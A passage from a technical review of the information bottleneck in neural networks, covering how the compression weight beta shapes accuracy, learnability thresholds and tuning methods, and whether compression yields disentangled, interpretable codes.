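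β affects how models respond to adversarial attacks as well as their accuracy on clean images. Alemi and colleagues added small perturbations to 30 images to make the ImageNet models classify each one as a soccer ball. The attack succeeded every time against the models without a bottleneck and 17 times out of 30 at β = 0.01. The other 13 attacks still caused errors by changing the predicted label to something other than "soccer ball". The perturbations also had to be larger at β = 0.01, with an average size of 43.3, compared with 6.5 for the new layers without a bottleneck.

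### Why moderate compression can raise test accuracy

Some patterns in a network's finite training sample do not recur in new data. If the code has more bits than are needed to identify the digit, the decoder can memorize the labels of particular training images, which improves accuracy only on those images.

Alemi and colleagues' curves fit this account. As β fell, the code's information about the label kept rising on the training set but not necessarily on the test set. At very small β, where the encoder's noise almost vanishes, the test error exceeded the training error. The best β lay between these very small values and the large values at which the code kept too little information to separate the digits.

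At β = 0.001, the information penalty is too small to outweigh the benefit of memorising a misclassified training image. If the code included a flag that was on for one such image and off for the other 59,999, the flag would carry about 17/60,000 bits on average. It would reduce the average prediction loss by at least 1/60,000 bits if the network had been confusing two digits and choosing the wrong one for that image. An optimiser with exact information terms would therefore add the flag at any β below about 0.06.

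The noise in the code probably accounts for much of the improvement in test accuracy. On each pass through the data, the decoder receives a different random code for the same image, so it must give the right answer across a region of the code space. This makes it hard to maintain a boundary that bends around one odd training image, because the codes near it keep moving. A positive β keeps the encoder from avoiding this problem by shrinking its noise. If this is right, the improvement depends on the Gaussian form of the code as well as on how many bits it holds, and another bottleneck with the same number of bits might not produce it.

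### When learning begins

Too high a β can prevent a network from learning anything. In *Learnability for the Information Bottleneck*, Wu, Fischer and colleagues (2019) trained VIB classifiers to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s after flipping 20% of the labels at random, and measured accuracy on the true labels. In the convention used here, accuracy stayed at the level of guessing until β fell to about 0.31, then rose sharply. They put β on the prediction term instead, so their threshold is the reciprocal, 3.25.

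The theory starts from the constant code, which scores zero at every β. Another code scores above zero only if

I(Z;Y) / I(X;Z) > β.

The learnability threshold is therefore the highest ratio that any code can reach. A code that beats the constant code at a given β also beats it at every smaller β, so a single value of β separates the two regimes. In the Gaussian example, the threshold was ρ², or 0.8.

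Finding the highest ratio over all possible codes is difficult, so Wu and colleagues derived conditions that are easier to check. One of them considers a subset S of the inputs and guarantees that learning is possible if

β < [Σ p(y|S)²/p(y) − 1] / [1/p(S) − 1],

where the sum runs over the labels. The right-hand side is large when S is a big group whose members nearly all have the same label, and when that label is rare outside the group. Wu and colleagues call the best such group the conspicuous subset.

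For two equally common digits, let S be all the true 0s, so p(S) = ½ and the denominator is 1. If 20% of labels are flipped, the two labels have probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 within S and ½ each overall, so the numerator is 0.64/0.5 + 0.04/0.5 − 1 = 0.36. For a flip probability of ε, the same calculation gives (1 − 2ε)².

As β falls, the first codes worth using carry very little information about the digit. A code that records the digit exactly carries 1 bit about the image but only 0.28 bits about the noisy label, so at β = 0.3 it scores −0.02, which is worse than a code that carries no information. A code that is wrong about the digit 40% of the time carries 0.029 bits about the image and 0.0104 about the label. The ratio of label information to image information is then close to 0.36, and the score at β = 0.3 is slightly positive. Near the threshold, the model therefore first learns a code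 that is only weakly related to the digit, and the code becomes more accurate as β falls further.

Wu and colleagues tested the prediction on two well-separated clusters of artificial data points in a plane, at 24 levels of label noise. They considered learning to have begun when the estimated I(X;Z) rose clearly above its level at the strongest compression. Some of their results, converted to the convention used here, are below.

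| Labels flipped | Predicted threshold | Observed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| 20% | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 40% | 0.040 | 0.041 |
| 48% | 0.0016 | 0.0017 |

The predicted and observed thresholds agree to within 7% at all 24 noise levels. At 20% noise, Wu and colleagues' other methods of estimating the threshold gave values between 0.35 and 0.37. The formula requires the true noise rate. When a neural network estimated the label probabilities from the data, the best of the methods still did well at moderate noise, but at 48% noise it estimated the threshold as 0.0034, twice the observed value.

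The handwritten digits started at 0.31, not 0.36, although the condition guarantees that a useful code exists at β = 0.34, for example. The shortfall must therefore come from the network or the bound. Wu and colleagues found that encoders with 128 units per hidden layer needed a smaller β than encoders with 512, and they argue that a network too small for the task behaves as if the classes overlapped. The prior may also have contributed. They used a learned mixture of 500 Gaussians in the artificial task, which can fit the codes closely, but a standard Gaussian for the digits. A poorly fitting prior raises the penalty on each bit above what β alone would suggest.

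A weight of 0.1 is well below the table's threshold for 20% wrong labels but above the threshold for 40%. If the code collapses at this weight when 40% of labels are wrong, the input may still be informative.

CIFAR-10 is a harder test. Wu and colleagues flipped 20% of its labels too, but mostly between similar classes, such as cats and dogs or cars and trucks. The predicted threshold was 0.954, far above the 0.36 for two digits with the same amount of noise, because some broad distinctions survive this kind of noise. By the formula above, a code that only separates cars and trucks from everything else is worth keeping at any β below about 0.94.

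The observed threshold was also 0.954, but only with a particular training schedule. Networks trained at a fixed β from the start learned nothing unless β was below 0.4. To find the codes for β between 0.4 and 0.954, Wu and colleagues first set β to 0.01, let the network start learning, and then raised β to its target over 10,000 steps. The networks kept what they had learned for the remaining 200,000 steps. A collapsed network is thus weak evidence that β is too high for the data, because training may have missed a better code.

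### Successive thresholds

With richer data, different pieces of information become worth encoding at different values of β. In the Gaussian case, when X and Y have many components, one can find directions in X that are each correlated with one direction in Y and with no other. Tavakoli and Bose (2026), in *What Should an Information Bottleneck Encoder Learn?*, set out the exact solution, in which each direction has its own squared correlation ρᵢ² and enters the code when β falls below that value. Changing β changes only the signal-to-noise ratio of each direction, not the direction itself.

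Suppose the sensor also records a second signal, which has a squared correlation of 0.3 with an independent target such as humidity. Above β = 0.8, the code is empty. As β falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the code holds only the temperature signal, with increasing precision. Below 0.3, it also includes the humidity signal. At β = 0.2, the code uses 2 bits for the temperature signal and 0.39 bits for the humidity signal, which provide 1 bit of information about temperature and 0.10 bits about humidity.

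For classification, Wu and colleagues conjectured that learning could stall after the first threshold until β crossed another, with each remaining group of examples harder to learn than the last. To find what is learned first in the full MNIST training set, they optimised one of their conditions directly. This split the images into a smaller cluster containing most of the 1s and a larger one containing nearly all the other digits, with ambiguous 1s in between. A code just below the threshold would therefore record little more than whether the digit is an easily recognised 1.

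Wu (2020), in *Intelligence, physics and information*, developed the conjecture into a formula for later transitions. At each transition, the code gains a new component of the maximum correlation between input and target, which is the strongest correlation obtainable between a function of the input and a function of the target. In classification, the new components correspond to new classes. An artificial dataset with three input values and three labels had two transitions, and a sweep on CIFAR-10 with noisy labels showed several.

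A related pattern appears in biology. *Informational blueprints reveal condition-dependent gene regulatory architectures* (2026) compresses DNA sequences with learned filters and relaxes the compression by adding filters, without changing β. The information rises in sharp steps separated by plateaus. For a simple gene circuit, it levelled off at two filters, matching the number of distinct regulatory proteins. This suggests that a sweep may reveal the structure of a problem, although the circuit was simple and its answer already known.

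Successive thresholds may help people interpret a code. If the code holds only one or two signals at a high β, a person can study those first and then lower β to see what is added. But signals enter in order of how strongly they predict the target. The first could be a blend of several familiar properties, and a property that people care about may enter late because it predicts the target only weakly.

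### Sweeps from 2026

In most recent experiments, accuracy changes little over a wide range of small weights and then falls. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026) provide one of the more detailed sweeps in *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints*. They trained networks with five hidden layers to classify video clips with sound into 100 classes, froze the networks, and fitted a 256-coordinate VIB to the last hidden layer. Some networks learned by ordinary backpropagation, with either all connections or only about 10% of them. Others used target propagation, which gives each layer its own training target, or a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between units that are active together.

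| Training method | β = 0 | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, all connections | 62.2% | 61.9% | 62.7% | 62.4% |
| Backpropagation, sparse | 57.9% | 58.5% | 59.1% | 55.7% |
| Target propagation, sparse | 57.2% | 57.6% | 57.2% | 54.6% |
| Hebbian rule, sparse | 55.6% | 57.7% | 56.9% | 51.1% |

In every row, the highest accuracy came at a positive β. The gains over β = 0 range from 0.4 to 2.1 points. At the two best settings in each row, the standard deviations across five training runs are between 0.4 and 1.6 points, so the smaller gains may be due to chance. The drops at β = 0.1 are clearer in the three sparse networks. Inoue and colleagues did not present results for higher values of β because accuracy fell rapidly for backpropagation and target propagation.

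The same β compressed the networks by very different amounts. Inoue and colleagues divided the rate by the estimated information about the label. As β rose from 0.001 to 0.1, this ratio fell from 79 to 9 for the Hebbian network but only from 308 to 248 for the fully connected one. The flat accuracy in the table's first row therefore partly reflects how little the bottleneck removed. Inoue and colleagues added the bottleneck after training, so their results cannot show whether β would have changed the features the networks learned.

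Guo and colleagues tested only two weights for the image code described earlier. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the classifier they designed the code for classified 68.60% of images correctly at β = 0.01 and 65.35% at β = 0.005. Accuracy was higher at the larger weight, but the method also removed coordinates with a low KL divergence during training, and two settings are too few to separate the effect of the weight from the effect of removing coordinates.

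Noise in the input can change which weight is best. *Robust Representation Learning for Spiking Neural Networks based on Conditional Information Bottleneck* (2026) studies networks whose units communicate in brief pulses, trained with a penalty only on information about the input that goes beyond the label. With little added noise, accuracy was almost the same at every β. With more noise, smaller weights generally did better, but a moderate increase in β sometimes produced a local peak in accuracy. A heavier weight may help the code ignore details that the noise has corrupted, but the effect was too inconsistent to predict.

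Tavakoli and Bose studied the other end of the range, where VIB collapses. They chose eight weights in advance and trained a separate VIB at each one on four image datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10, house numbers from street photographs (SVHN) and STL-10. They repeated the experiment with ten random seeds. For comparison, they trained an image network once without compression, froze it, and fitted only a small compressor and decoder for each weight. Averaged over all weights and datasets, accuracy was 57.3% for VIB and 65.6% for the frozen network with compressors. Most of the difference came from the strongest compression.

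Tavakoli and Bose prove that a frozen representation can support the best code at every β if it has lost no information about the target, but that it can never support a better code than unrestricted training could find. The advantage they measured from freezing the network must therefore come from easier training or a better fit to the bounds. These results, like the CIFAR-10 networks that learned only when β started low, suggest that some of the accuracy lost at high β is avoidable. Accuracy at the high-β end of a VIB sweep is therefore best read as a lower limit on how well a heavily compressed code can predict.

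## When does the weight fail to trace the trade-off, and how should it be set?

In the temperature example, each β between 0 and 0.8 selected a different code, so a sweep over β traced the whole information curve, which gives the greatest I(Z;Y) attainable at each level of I(X;Z). The sweep worked because β selects the point where the curve's slope equals β, and each slope occurs only once on that curve. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2018) shows that for many classification problems the curve has only two slopes, 1 and 0.

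### A straight line, then a flat one

Suppose the image fully determines the digit. The data processing inequality limits I(Z;Y) to I(X;Z), and the entropy of the digit limits it to about 3.32 bits. An encoder can reach these limits by outputting the correct digit with probability α and a blank otherwise. Both I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) are then 3.32α bits, so raising α from 0 to 1 moves the code up a straight line of slope 1 to a corner where both terms are 3.32 bits. Beyond the corner the curve is flat, because further bits about the image add nothing about the digit.

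The bottleneck objective gives this encoder a score of 3.32α(1 − β). For any β strictly between 0 and 1, the score is highest at α = 1, so β = 0.01 and β = 0.99 select the same corner. All codes on the sloping line have the same score at β = 1, as do all codes on the flat line at β = 0, so no value of β singles out a 2-bit code. Anyone who wants the corner itself can use any β strictly between 0 and 1.

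The condition is common because most training sets contain each image only once, with one label. Within the training data, the label is therefore a function of the image, even if people would disagree about the label. Kolchinsky and colleagues also prove that if the labels depart from a function of the input by a small amount ε, the best codes for all β lie within roughly −ε log ε of the corner.

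In the experiments with randomly flipped labels, the thresholds were well below 1, although each training image also had a single label. Presumably those networks could not easily memorise which labels were wrong, so the flips acted as noise.

Kolchinsky and colleagues tested the argument on MNIST with a two-coordinate code and the pairwise estimate of I(X;Z) described earlier, which is tighter than the VIB rate. They trained 20 networks at each β and kept the one with the best score. Only three kinds of code appeared. At β = 0, the code held about 8 nats of information about the image. At any positive β up to about 0.45, it formed ten compact clusters, one per digit, which put it at the corner, and above 0.45 it collapsed.

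In theory, the collapse should happen at β = 1. Kolchinsky and colleagues list several possible reasons for the difference, including errors in the information estimate, a limited encoder and difficult optimisation. Optimisation seems the most likely, because the network could represent a better code than the one it learned at β = 0.6. The ten-cluster code it found when β was below 0.45 would still score about 0.4 × 2.30 = 0.92 nats at 0.6, while a collapsed code scores zero.

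### Squaring the compression term

Their remedy is to maximise

I(Z;Y) − β I(X;Z)².

The penalty for one more bit now rises with the number of bits already in the code. On the sloping line, where both information terms equal r, the score is r − βr², which peaks at r = 1/(2β). Each β therefore gives a different point on the line until r reaches the corner.

On MNIST, the squared version produced ten clusters at β = 0.05, six at 0.2, three at 0.5 and one at 2. Varying β now produces intermediate codes, although they are more compressed than the formula predicts. At β = 0.2 the formula gives 2.5 nats, more than the 2.30 needed to keep all ten digits apart, but only six clusters formed. At β = 0.5 it gives 1 nat, but the three clusters shown by Kolchinsky and colleagues carry about 0.64.

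Those three clusters are less helpful to a human reader than they might sound. One held the 1s, one held the 7s, and the third held all the other digits. Other runs at the same β grouped the digits differently. The objective gives two groupings the same score if their groups have the same sizes. With photographs, merging border collies with teapots would then score as well as merging them with golden retrievers. The blank-or-digit encoder is also optimal at every point on the line, and it gives no simplified view of the images. A code can therefore lie exactly on the information curve without containing any grouping that a person would recognise.

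### Why VIB fades instead of jumping

Alemi and colleagues' digit classifier matched neither the theory nor this experiment. Its error began to rise sharply at a β of about 0.01, and the digits merged gradually in the two-coordinate version.

*Flexible Variational Information Bottleneck* (Kudo, Ono and colleagues, 2024) helps to separate the causes by deriving the best VIB code for d equally common classes, using a quadratic approximation to the prediction term and a standard Gaussian prior. The code needs only d − 1 coordinates, each with noise variance β. Each class has its own mean, and the means are all equally far apart. As β rises, they shrink towards zero in proportion to √(1 − β).

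Putting these values into the KL formula gives a rate of

R = ½(d − 1) log₂(1/β) bits.

For ten digits, the rate and the chance that a single noisy draw leads to the correct digit are as follows.

| β | Rate in bits | Correct from one draw |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 44.8 | nearly 100% |
| 0.01 | 29.9 | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 14.9 | nearly 100% |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 92% |
| 0.7 | 2.3 | 69% |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 36% |
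| 1 | 0 | 10% |

This code depends on the image only through its label, so it never holds more than 3.32 bits about the image. At β = 0.01 the bound is 29.9 bits, of which at least 26 are slack. The slack grows as the classes move further apart relative to the noise, so the last bit of certainty about the digit adds far more to the bound than the first. The loose bound therefore replaces the sudden drop at β = 1 with a gradual decline, which is similar to what squaring is designed to do.

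However, the decline in the table starts far above 0.01. The loose bound can explain gradual fading, but probably not losses at weights as small as 0.01. In *Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, Pan, Niu and colleagues (2020) trained a VIB on MNIST at β = 0.01 and found that it retained only 2.01 of a possible 2.30 nats about the label on the training images. The ideal code in the table would retain almost all 2.30.

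The early rise in error more likely comes from the encoder and its training. An encoder that uses 100 bits to convey the digit incurs a penalty of 3.3 bits at β = 0.033, which equals all the information the digit carries, so it must find a more compact layout or collapse. The ideal encoder conveys the same digit with 14.9 bits at β = 0.1, for a penalty of only 1.5 bits. A real encoder must also place difficult images correctly, and it starts from a random layout in which the code is not yet useful. Nobody seems to have measured how much each of these factors contributes to the rise.

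### Why a weight does not carry over to another model

The same β can produce quite different amounts of compression. In the formula above, the rate at β = 0.01 is 29.9 bits for ten classes but only 3.3 bits for two. Wu and colleagues found with small networks that changing the number of hidden units can move the point at which learning begins. The number of coordinates should not matter to an ideal encoder, which can leave spare coordinates unused without adding to the rate, but Alemi and colleagues' codes with 2 and 256 coordinates responded differently to β.

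Changing the loss also changes what β means. The ordinary β is a pure number as long as both terms are in the same unit. The squared version's β is measured per bit or per nat, so its value depends on the unit. To reach the same point on the curve, the squared version needs a weight of β/(2 I(X;Z)). When Pan and colleagues tuned models to an I(X;Z) of 2.30 nats on MNIST, they needed β = 0.01 for VIB but 0.001 for its squared version. The effective weight also changes if a program averages the KL cost over coordinates instead of summing it. With 256 coordinates, a nominal β of 1 becomes about 0.004.

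Crescimanna and Graham (2020), in *The Variational InfoMax Learning Objective*, attribute some of the trouble to the loose bound and the arbitrary choice of prior. Their alternative penalises the distance between the prior and the overall distribution of codes, rather than the divergence for each image, so its β is not a weight on the rate. On MNIST the alternative had an error of 1.10%, against 1.13% for VIB, a difference of three images. Their CIFAR-10 experiments are more relevant here, because the width of the prior affected results along with β. In principle, the width should not matter for VIB, because an encoder can stretch its whole code to fit a wider prior and the decoder can undo the stretching, with no change in the rate. If width matters in practice, the reason must lie in how the network is built or trained.

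Models trained with the same β may therefore have different levels of compression. It is safer to compare them at the same measured rate, or better still at the same estimate of I(X;Z), and to report the accuracy of each.

### Trade-offs with dents in them

A weighted sum also misses some of the best codes when the frontier curves inwards. Suppose there are only three codes: a constant, a code that uses 1 bit and gives 0.3 bits about the target, and a code that uses 2 bits and gives 1 bit. The middle code is the best choice under a 1-bit limit. But no weight selects it, because it beats the constant only if β is below 0.3 and beats the 2-bit code only if β is above 0.7.

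The true information curve has no such dents, because one can always use one code part of the time and another the rest, which reaches every point on the straight line between them. Hard clusterings, which assign each input to exactly one group, do not allow this mixing.

Tan, Tegmark and Chuang (2022), in *Pareto-optimal clustering with the primal deterministic information bottleneck*, measured how much a weighted sum can miss in that setting. They grouped letters of the alphabet to predict the next character in English text, and penalized each grouping by its entropy, H(Z). In a reduced version with ten symbols, they could check all 115,975 possible groupings. Ninety-four were optimal, meaning that no other grouping had both lower entropy and more information about the next character. The standard algorithm for the weighted sum found nine groupings, all of them optimal, but could not reach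 the other 85.

Some of the groupings that the weighted sum misses are ones a person might want. With the full alphabet, prominent points on the frontier separated the space from the letters, or the vowels from most of the consonants. Others gave "q" its own group, which adds little information to the representation because the letter is rare, but improves prediction a good deal because "u" nearly always follows it. Tan and colleagues report that a large majority of the points, including these, cannot be found by optimizing the weighted sum.

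Their own algorithm starts with every symbol in a separate group and repeatedly merges pairs of groups. It keeps the groupings that no other grouping beats, and sometimes explores those just short of the frontier. In the ten-symbol test, it found all 94 groupings on the frontier. Its running time grew with about the fifth power of the number of symbols, so it can't replace VIB on images.

Squaring the compression term can recover codes in shallow dents in the frontier. In the three-code example, the middle code is optimal for squared weights between about 0.23 and 0.30. If it carried only 0.2 bits about the target, no squared weight would select it. The frontier between accuracy and a measure of interpretability may well have dents too, since it need not be concave. A researcher who adds an interpretability score to the loss with a fixed weight could therefore miss the best compromises.

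### Separate runs and rising weights

Researchers usually set β by training a new model at each of several values and comparing the models on held-out data. Kudo and colleagues used 15 values, from 10⁻⁶ to 1. One VIB run on MNIST took them 528 seconds, so the full set would take a little over two hours. That is tolerable for MNIST, but larger models would need much more compute, especially with repeated runs at each value. The models may also change abruptly between neighbouring values of β, and some may collapse only because training failed.

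Raising β during training addresses the last problem. The network first learns a useful code at a small β and then compresses it, as in Wu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. This would probably also help with the collapse at 0.45 on MNIST, because a good code learned at a lower β would have remained good at a higher one. However, the final code depends on how β was raised as well as on its final value. One still has to decide where to stop, and a model saved partway through a quick rise may not have converged at its current β.

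### Aiming for a chosen amount of information

Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2019), in *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian*, let the user choose a level of compression instead of a weight. They prove that any penalty u(I(X;Z)), including the square, traces the sloping part of the information curve if u is increasing and strictly convex, so that each extra bit adds more to the penalty than the last. The weight that selects a point with r bits is the slope of the curve at r divided by the slope of u at r. When the label is a function of the input, the curve's slope at that point is 1, so the user can calculate the weight before training.

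To aim for r* bits, they use the penalty

β exp[η(I(X;Z) − r*)]

with a large η, such as 200. This costs almost nothing below the target and becomes enormous just above it, much like a hard limit. For a target of 2 bits on MNIST, the theory gives 1.974 bits at β = 1 and 1.963 at β = 8. An eightfold error in the weight hardly matters. In experiments, networks came close to the 2-bit target over a wide range of weights.

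A second test used a target of 16 bits on TREC-6, a set of questions in six categories, and the estimated information again settled near the target. But 12.4 bits are enough to identify any one of the 5,452 training questions, so an estimate of 16 bits for those questions must be too high. The method controls the estimate, which may differ from the information itself. Applying the same penalty to VIB's rate would make the target an upper limit on the information in the code, and the actual amount might be much lower.

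In practice, the networks also tended to form whole clusters, so the information changed in steps, and some targets fell between those steps. A gentle penalty behaves much like the original objective and fails in the same way. A steep one makes many weights give nearly the same code, which helps in hitting a target but not in tracing the trade-off curve. Kudo and colleagues point out that choosing the target number of bits usually still requires trial and error.

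### One training run for every weight

Flexible VIB builds on the formula behind the table. Kudo and colleagues noticed that β only rescales the ideal class means and sets the noise, so they train a network h(x) once, with a mean squared error loss, to send each input to a fixed point for its class. After training, the user can pick any β from 0 to 1. The program multiplies h(x) by √(1 − β), adds noise with variance β, and scales the decoder to match.

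The quadratic approximation limits the decoder's confidence (to 88% with two classes, for example), so flexible VIB adds a fixed correction that sharpens the probabilities without changing the predicted class. Its single run took 439 seconds on MNIST, less than one ordinary VIB run. Across four image datasets and one heart-rhythm dataset, flexible VIB's average accuracy was 92.38%, compared with 92.22% for VIB and 92.14% for a network without a bottleneck. These figures use the best β for each method. On CIFAR-10, flexible VIB was slightly less accurate than VIB, at 86.55% against 87.19%.

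The clearer gain was in calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often its predictions are correct. The average calibration error was 1.02%, against 1.72% for VIB and 1.27% for the best competing method in the comparison. Because β remains adjustable, one can tune it on validation data.

Flexible VIB's theory assumes balanced classes, and the method works only for classification. A more serious problem for interpretation is that all the weights share the same h(x), so a higher β gives a shorter and noisier version of the same code, with the same features. The method also fixes the class points in advance at equal distances from each other, so those distances cannot show that 3s resemble 8s. Flexible VIB is a good way to choose β for prediction, but its sweep gives little evidence of what a network would learn under stronger compression.

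### Doing without a weight

Pan and colleagues try to reach the corner directly. Their disentangled information bottleneck has two codes, Z and S, and minimises

−I(Z;Y) − I(X;S,Y) + I(S;Z).

The first term makes Z predict the label. The second makes S, together with the label, sufficient to reconstruct the image. The third penalizes information shared between the two codes. If S must hold everything about the image except its label, and Z may not overlap with S, then Z can hold only the label. The exact objective provably reaches the corner at its global minimum, with no β to tune.

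On MNIST, with I(X;Z) at about 2.30 nats, the new method's Z held 2.25 nats of information about the label on training images and 2.17 on test images, compared with 2.01 and 1.99 for VIB at the same level of compression. The new method also resisted small adversarial changes better, with 90.2% accuracy on altered test images compared with 73.4% for VIB. These results support the claim of near-maximum compression with little loss, though only the ideal objective achieves it with no loss.

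Pan and colleagues motivate their method with a theorem that raising β always reduces I(Z;Y) in the ordinary bottleneck, unless the code is already empty. This conflicts with the result of Kolchinsky and colleagues. The four-image example is a counterexample to the theorem, because its digit code is optimal at every β between 0 and 1 and always holds 1 bit about the digit. The theorem assumes that the solution changes smoothly with β, which fails at a corner. The gap Pan and colleagues measured is real, but it comes from the bounds and training of VIB and is not inherent to the bottleneck.

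Their disentangled method needs a decoder that reconstructs whole images and a second network trained to detect overlap between the codes, and such adversarial training can be unstable. The comparison also tests VIB at a level of compression that does not suit it. At a smaller weight, Alemi and colleagues' VIB reached 98.87% test accuracy, compared with roughly 98% for the disentangled method. Kudo and colleagues note that compressing the training data as much as possible need not give the best predictions on new data.

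The corner may not suit a human reader either. For a digit classifier, a code there contains only the digit's identity, not the strokes or loops that led the model to it. Someone who wants to inspect those features may need a code with more information than the prediction requires, and the disentangled bottleneck has no setting for that. Separate VIB runs are slower, but each can learn different features. The most useful approach for interpretation therefore seems to be starting each run at a low β, raising it slowly, and comparing the results by measured information.

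## Does compression alone make each coordinate meaningful?

A well-chosen weight can leave a code with few active coordinates and little irrelevant information. To interpret the code, a person also needs each active coordinate to stand for something recognisable. Most of the evidence on whether compression achieves this comes from the β-VAE, the version of the bottleneck whose target is the input image.

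### The case for yes

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues introduced the method in *β-VAE* (2017) as a generalisation of the ordinary variational autoencoder (VAE), which fixes β at 1. They tested it on 737,280 small images, now called dSprites, of a heart, oval or square that varied in size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. At β = 4, two coordinates followed position, one followed size and two followed rotation. At β = 1, all but one of the coordinates mixed at least two factors. On photographs of faces, a β-VAE with β = 250 had separate coordinates for head angle, emotion and hair style, while the ordinary VAE mixed head angle with emotion and gender.

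These weights are far larger than the 0.001 to 0.01 that worked best for classifying digits. They would be useless if the information terms were exact, because when the target is the input, the objective becomes (1 − β) I(X;Z), which a constant code maximizes whenever β exceeds 1. The β-VAE avoids this because its decoder treats the pixels as independent given the code. Suppose an image has 100 pixels that are either all on or all off, with equal probability. The image has 1 bit of entropy, but without a code the decoder must guess each pixel separately, for a loss of 100 bits. One bit of code removes the whole loss, so keeping it improves the objective at any β up to about 100.

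Higgins and colleagues therefore suggest comparing models by βM/N, where M is the number of coordinates and N the number of input values. With 10 coordinates and the 4,096 pixels of a dSprites image, β = 4 gives a βM/N of about 0.01.

There are three reasons to expect a larger weight to make the coordinates more readable. The first is that the KL penalty switches off coordinates the decoder doesn't need. In *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018), Burgess, Higgins and colleagues trained models on images of a blob that varied only in position. The ordinary VAE spread the two position factors over four coordinates, and small changes in the code sometimes made the blob jump. At β = 150, the model used two coordinates, and the blob moved smoothly.

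Compression also affects which images get nearby codes. A heavier weight makes the noisy codes of different images overlap, so the decoder sometimes confuses them. Confusing two images adds the least error when they look alike, so similar images end up close together. When the target is a label, compression merges the codes of images that need the same prediction, as it did with the thin 3 and the thick 3.

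Finally, a tight bottleneck first lets through the factors most useful for reconstruction. Burgess and colleagues gave a model the true factors of dSprites, added a learned amount of noise to each, and raised the allowed KL divergence from 0.5 to 25 nats during training. At 3.1 nats the reconstructions showed only the position of the shape. Size had appeared by 7.3 nats, the type of shape by 15.4 and rotation by 23.8. Position comes first because drawing a shape a few pixels out of place makes many pixels wrong.

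This experiment shows the order in which factors become worth encoding. It doesn't show that a network would find the factors, because Burgess and colleagues had already placed each one on its own coordinate. They then trained a β-VAE on coloured dSprites with the same gradual increase in capacity. Judging from the images by eye, they found that its coordinates appeared to separate position, size, shape, rotation and colour. For photographs of chairs, they thought the right coordinates were unclear.

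### Rotating the code

Suppose a code has one coordinate for slant, s, and one for thickness, t. Now replace them with

(s + t)/√2 and (s − t)/√2.

This turns the code by 45 degrees. Neither new coordinate has an obvious name, but together they hold exactly the same information.

The bottleneck objective may not distinguish the two codes. If the encoder can output any Gaussian, with mean μ and a full covariance matrix Σ, its KL divergence from a standard Gaussian prior is

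½(|μ|² + tr Σ − ln det Σ − K)

for a code with K coordinates. A rotation U changes the mean to Uμ and the covariance to UΣUᵀ. The length of the mean, the trace and the determinant all stay the same, so the rate does too. The decoder can undo the rotation by applying Uᵀ before doing anything else. In a digit classifier with a linear decoder, this just means replacing the weight matrix W with WUᵀ. Prediction and rate are both unchanged, so every orientation of the code gets the same score at every β.

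Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, give a formal proof for the VAE. They conclude that researchers cannot claim that methods of this kind, with a rotationally symmetric prior, produce disentangled codes by design. The proof does not depend on the target, so it also applies to VIB classifiers.

Requiring the coordinates to be independent doesn't help make each one meaningful. If slant and thickness are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, so are their scaled sum and difference, even though each of these mixes slant with thickness.

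### Two ways to score a code

To find out whether trained codes are tangled in practice, researchers need a score. Higgins and colleagues proposed one based on pairs of images:

1. Pick a factor, such as size, and generate pairs of images that share its value but otherwise vary at random.
2. Encode both images and record how much each coordinate differs between them.
3. Average these differences over many pairs, and ask a linear classifier to identify the shared factor.

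The score is the classifier's accuracy. If one coordinate tracks only size, it will not differ between images of the same size, so the classifier can tell that size is what they share.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, proposed the mutual information gap instead. For a factor V, let a and b be the coordinates that carry the most and second most information about it. The gap is

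[I(Zₐ;V) − I(Z_b;V)] / H(V),

averaged over the factors. It is 1 when each factor has a coordinate that determines it and no other coordinate says anything about it.

The four images of thin and thick 3s and 8s illustrate how the scores work. Each code below holds both bits of information about the image. The "mixed" coordinate is 1 for a thin 3 or a thick 8 and 0 otherwise.

| Code | Accuracy in the pairs test | Mutual information gap |
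|---|---|---|
| Digit and thickness | 100% | 1 |
| The same code turned by 45 degrees | 50% (guessing) | 0 |
| Thickness and the mixed coordinate | 100% | 0.5 |
| One coordinate per image | 50% (guessing) | 0 |

In the third code, neither coordinate alone holds any information about the digit, but the code still gets a perfect score on the pairs test. When two images share a thickness, only the mixed coordinate can differ, and when they share a digit, both coordinates can, so the classifier easily tells the cases apart.

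The pairs test was also rather easy on dSprites. The first ten principal components of the raw pixels scored 84.9%, even though Higgins and colleagues note that such components don't generally line up with the underlying factors. The β-VAE at β = 4 scored 99.2%, and the ordinary VAE scored 61.6%.

The mutual information gap is a stricter measure, and it is sometimes too strict. The two rotation coordinates in the β-VAE seemed to encode the sine and cosine of the angle. A person could learn to read such a pair, but it would get a low score because both coordinates are informative about the same factor.

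### How a diagonal encoder breaks the tie

The rotation argument requires an encoder with a full covariance matrix. Most VAEs and VIB classifiers use a diagonal one, with independent noise in each coordinate. If the noise is narrow in one coordinate and wide in another, rotating the code makes the noise correlated, which a diagonal encoder cannot represent. Rolínek and colleagues show that this restriction, which they assume people adopted for convenience, makes some orientations better than others.

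In one of their examples, noise in a two-coordinate code adds 50σ₁² + 3σ₂² to the squared reconstruction error. When the noise is small and the means are fixed, the KL divergence depends only on the product σ₁σ₂. For a given KL divergence, the added error is lowest, at 24.5σ₁σ₂, when the first coordinate is about four times as precise as the second. Rotating the code by 45 degrees changes the added error to 30.5σ₁² + 22.5σ₂². Both coordinates now affect the error about equally, so making one more precise than the other helps little, and the lowest added error is 52.4σ₁σ₂. The rotated code would need about 1.1 more bits of KL divergence to match the original's error.

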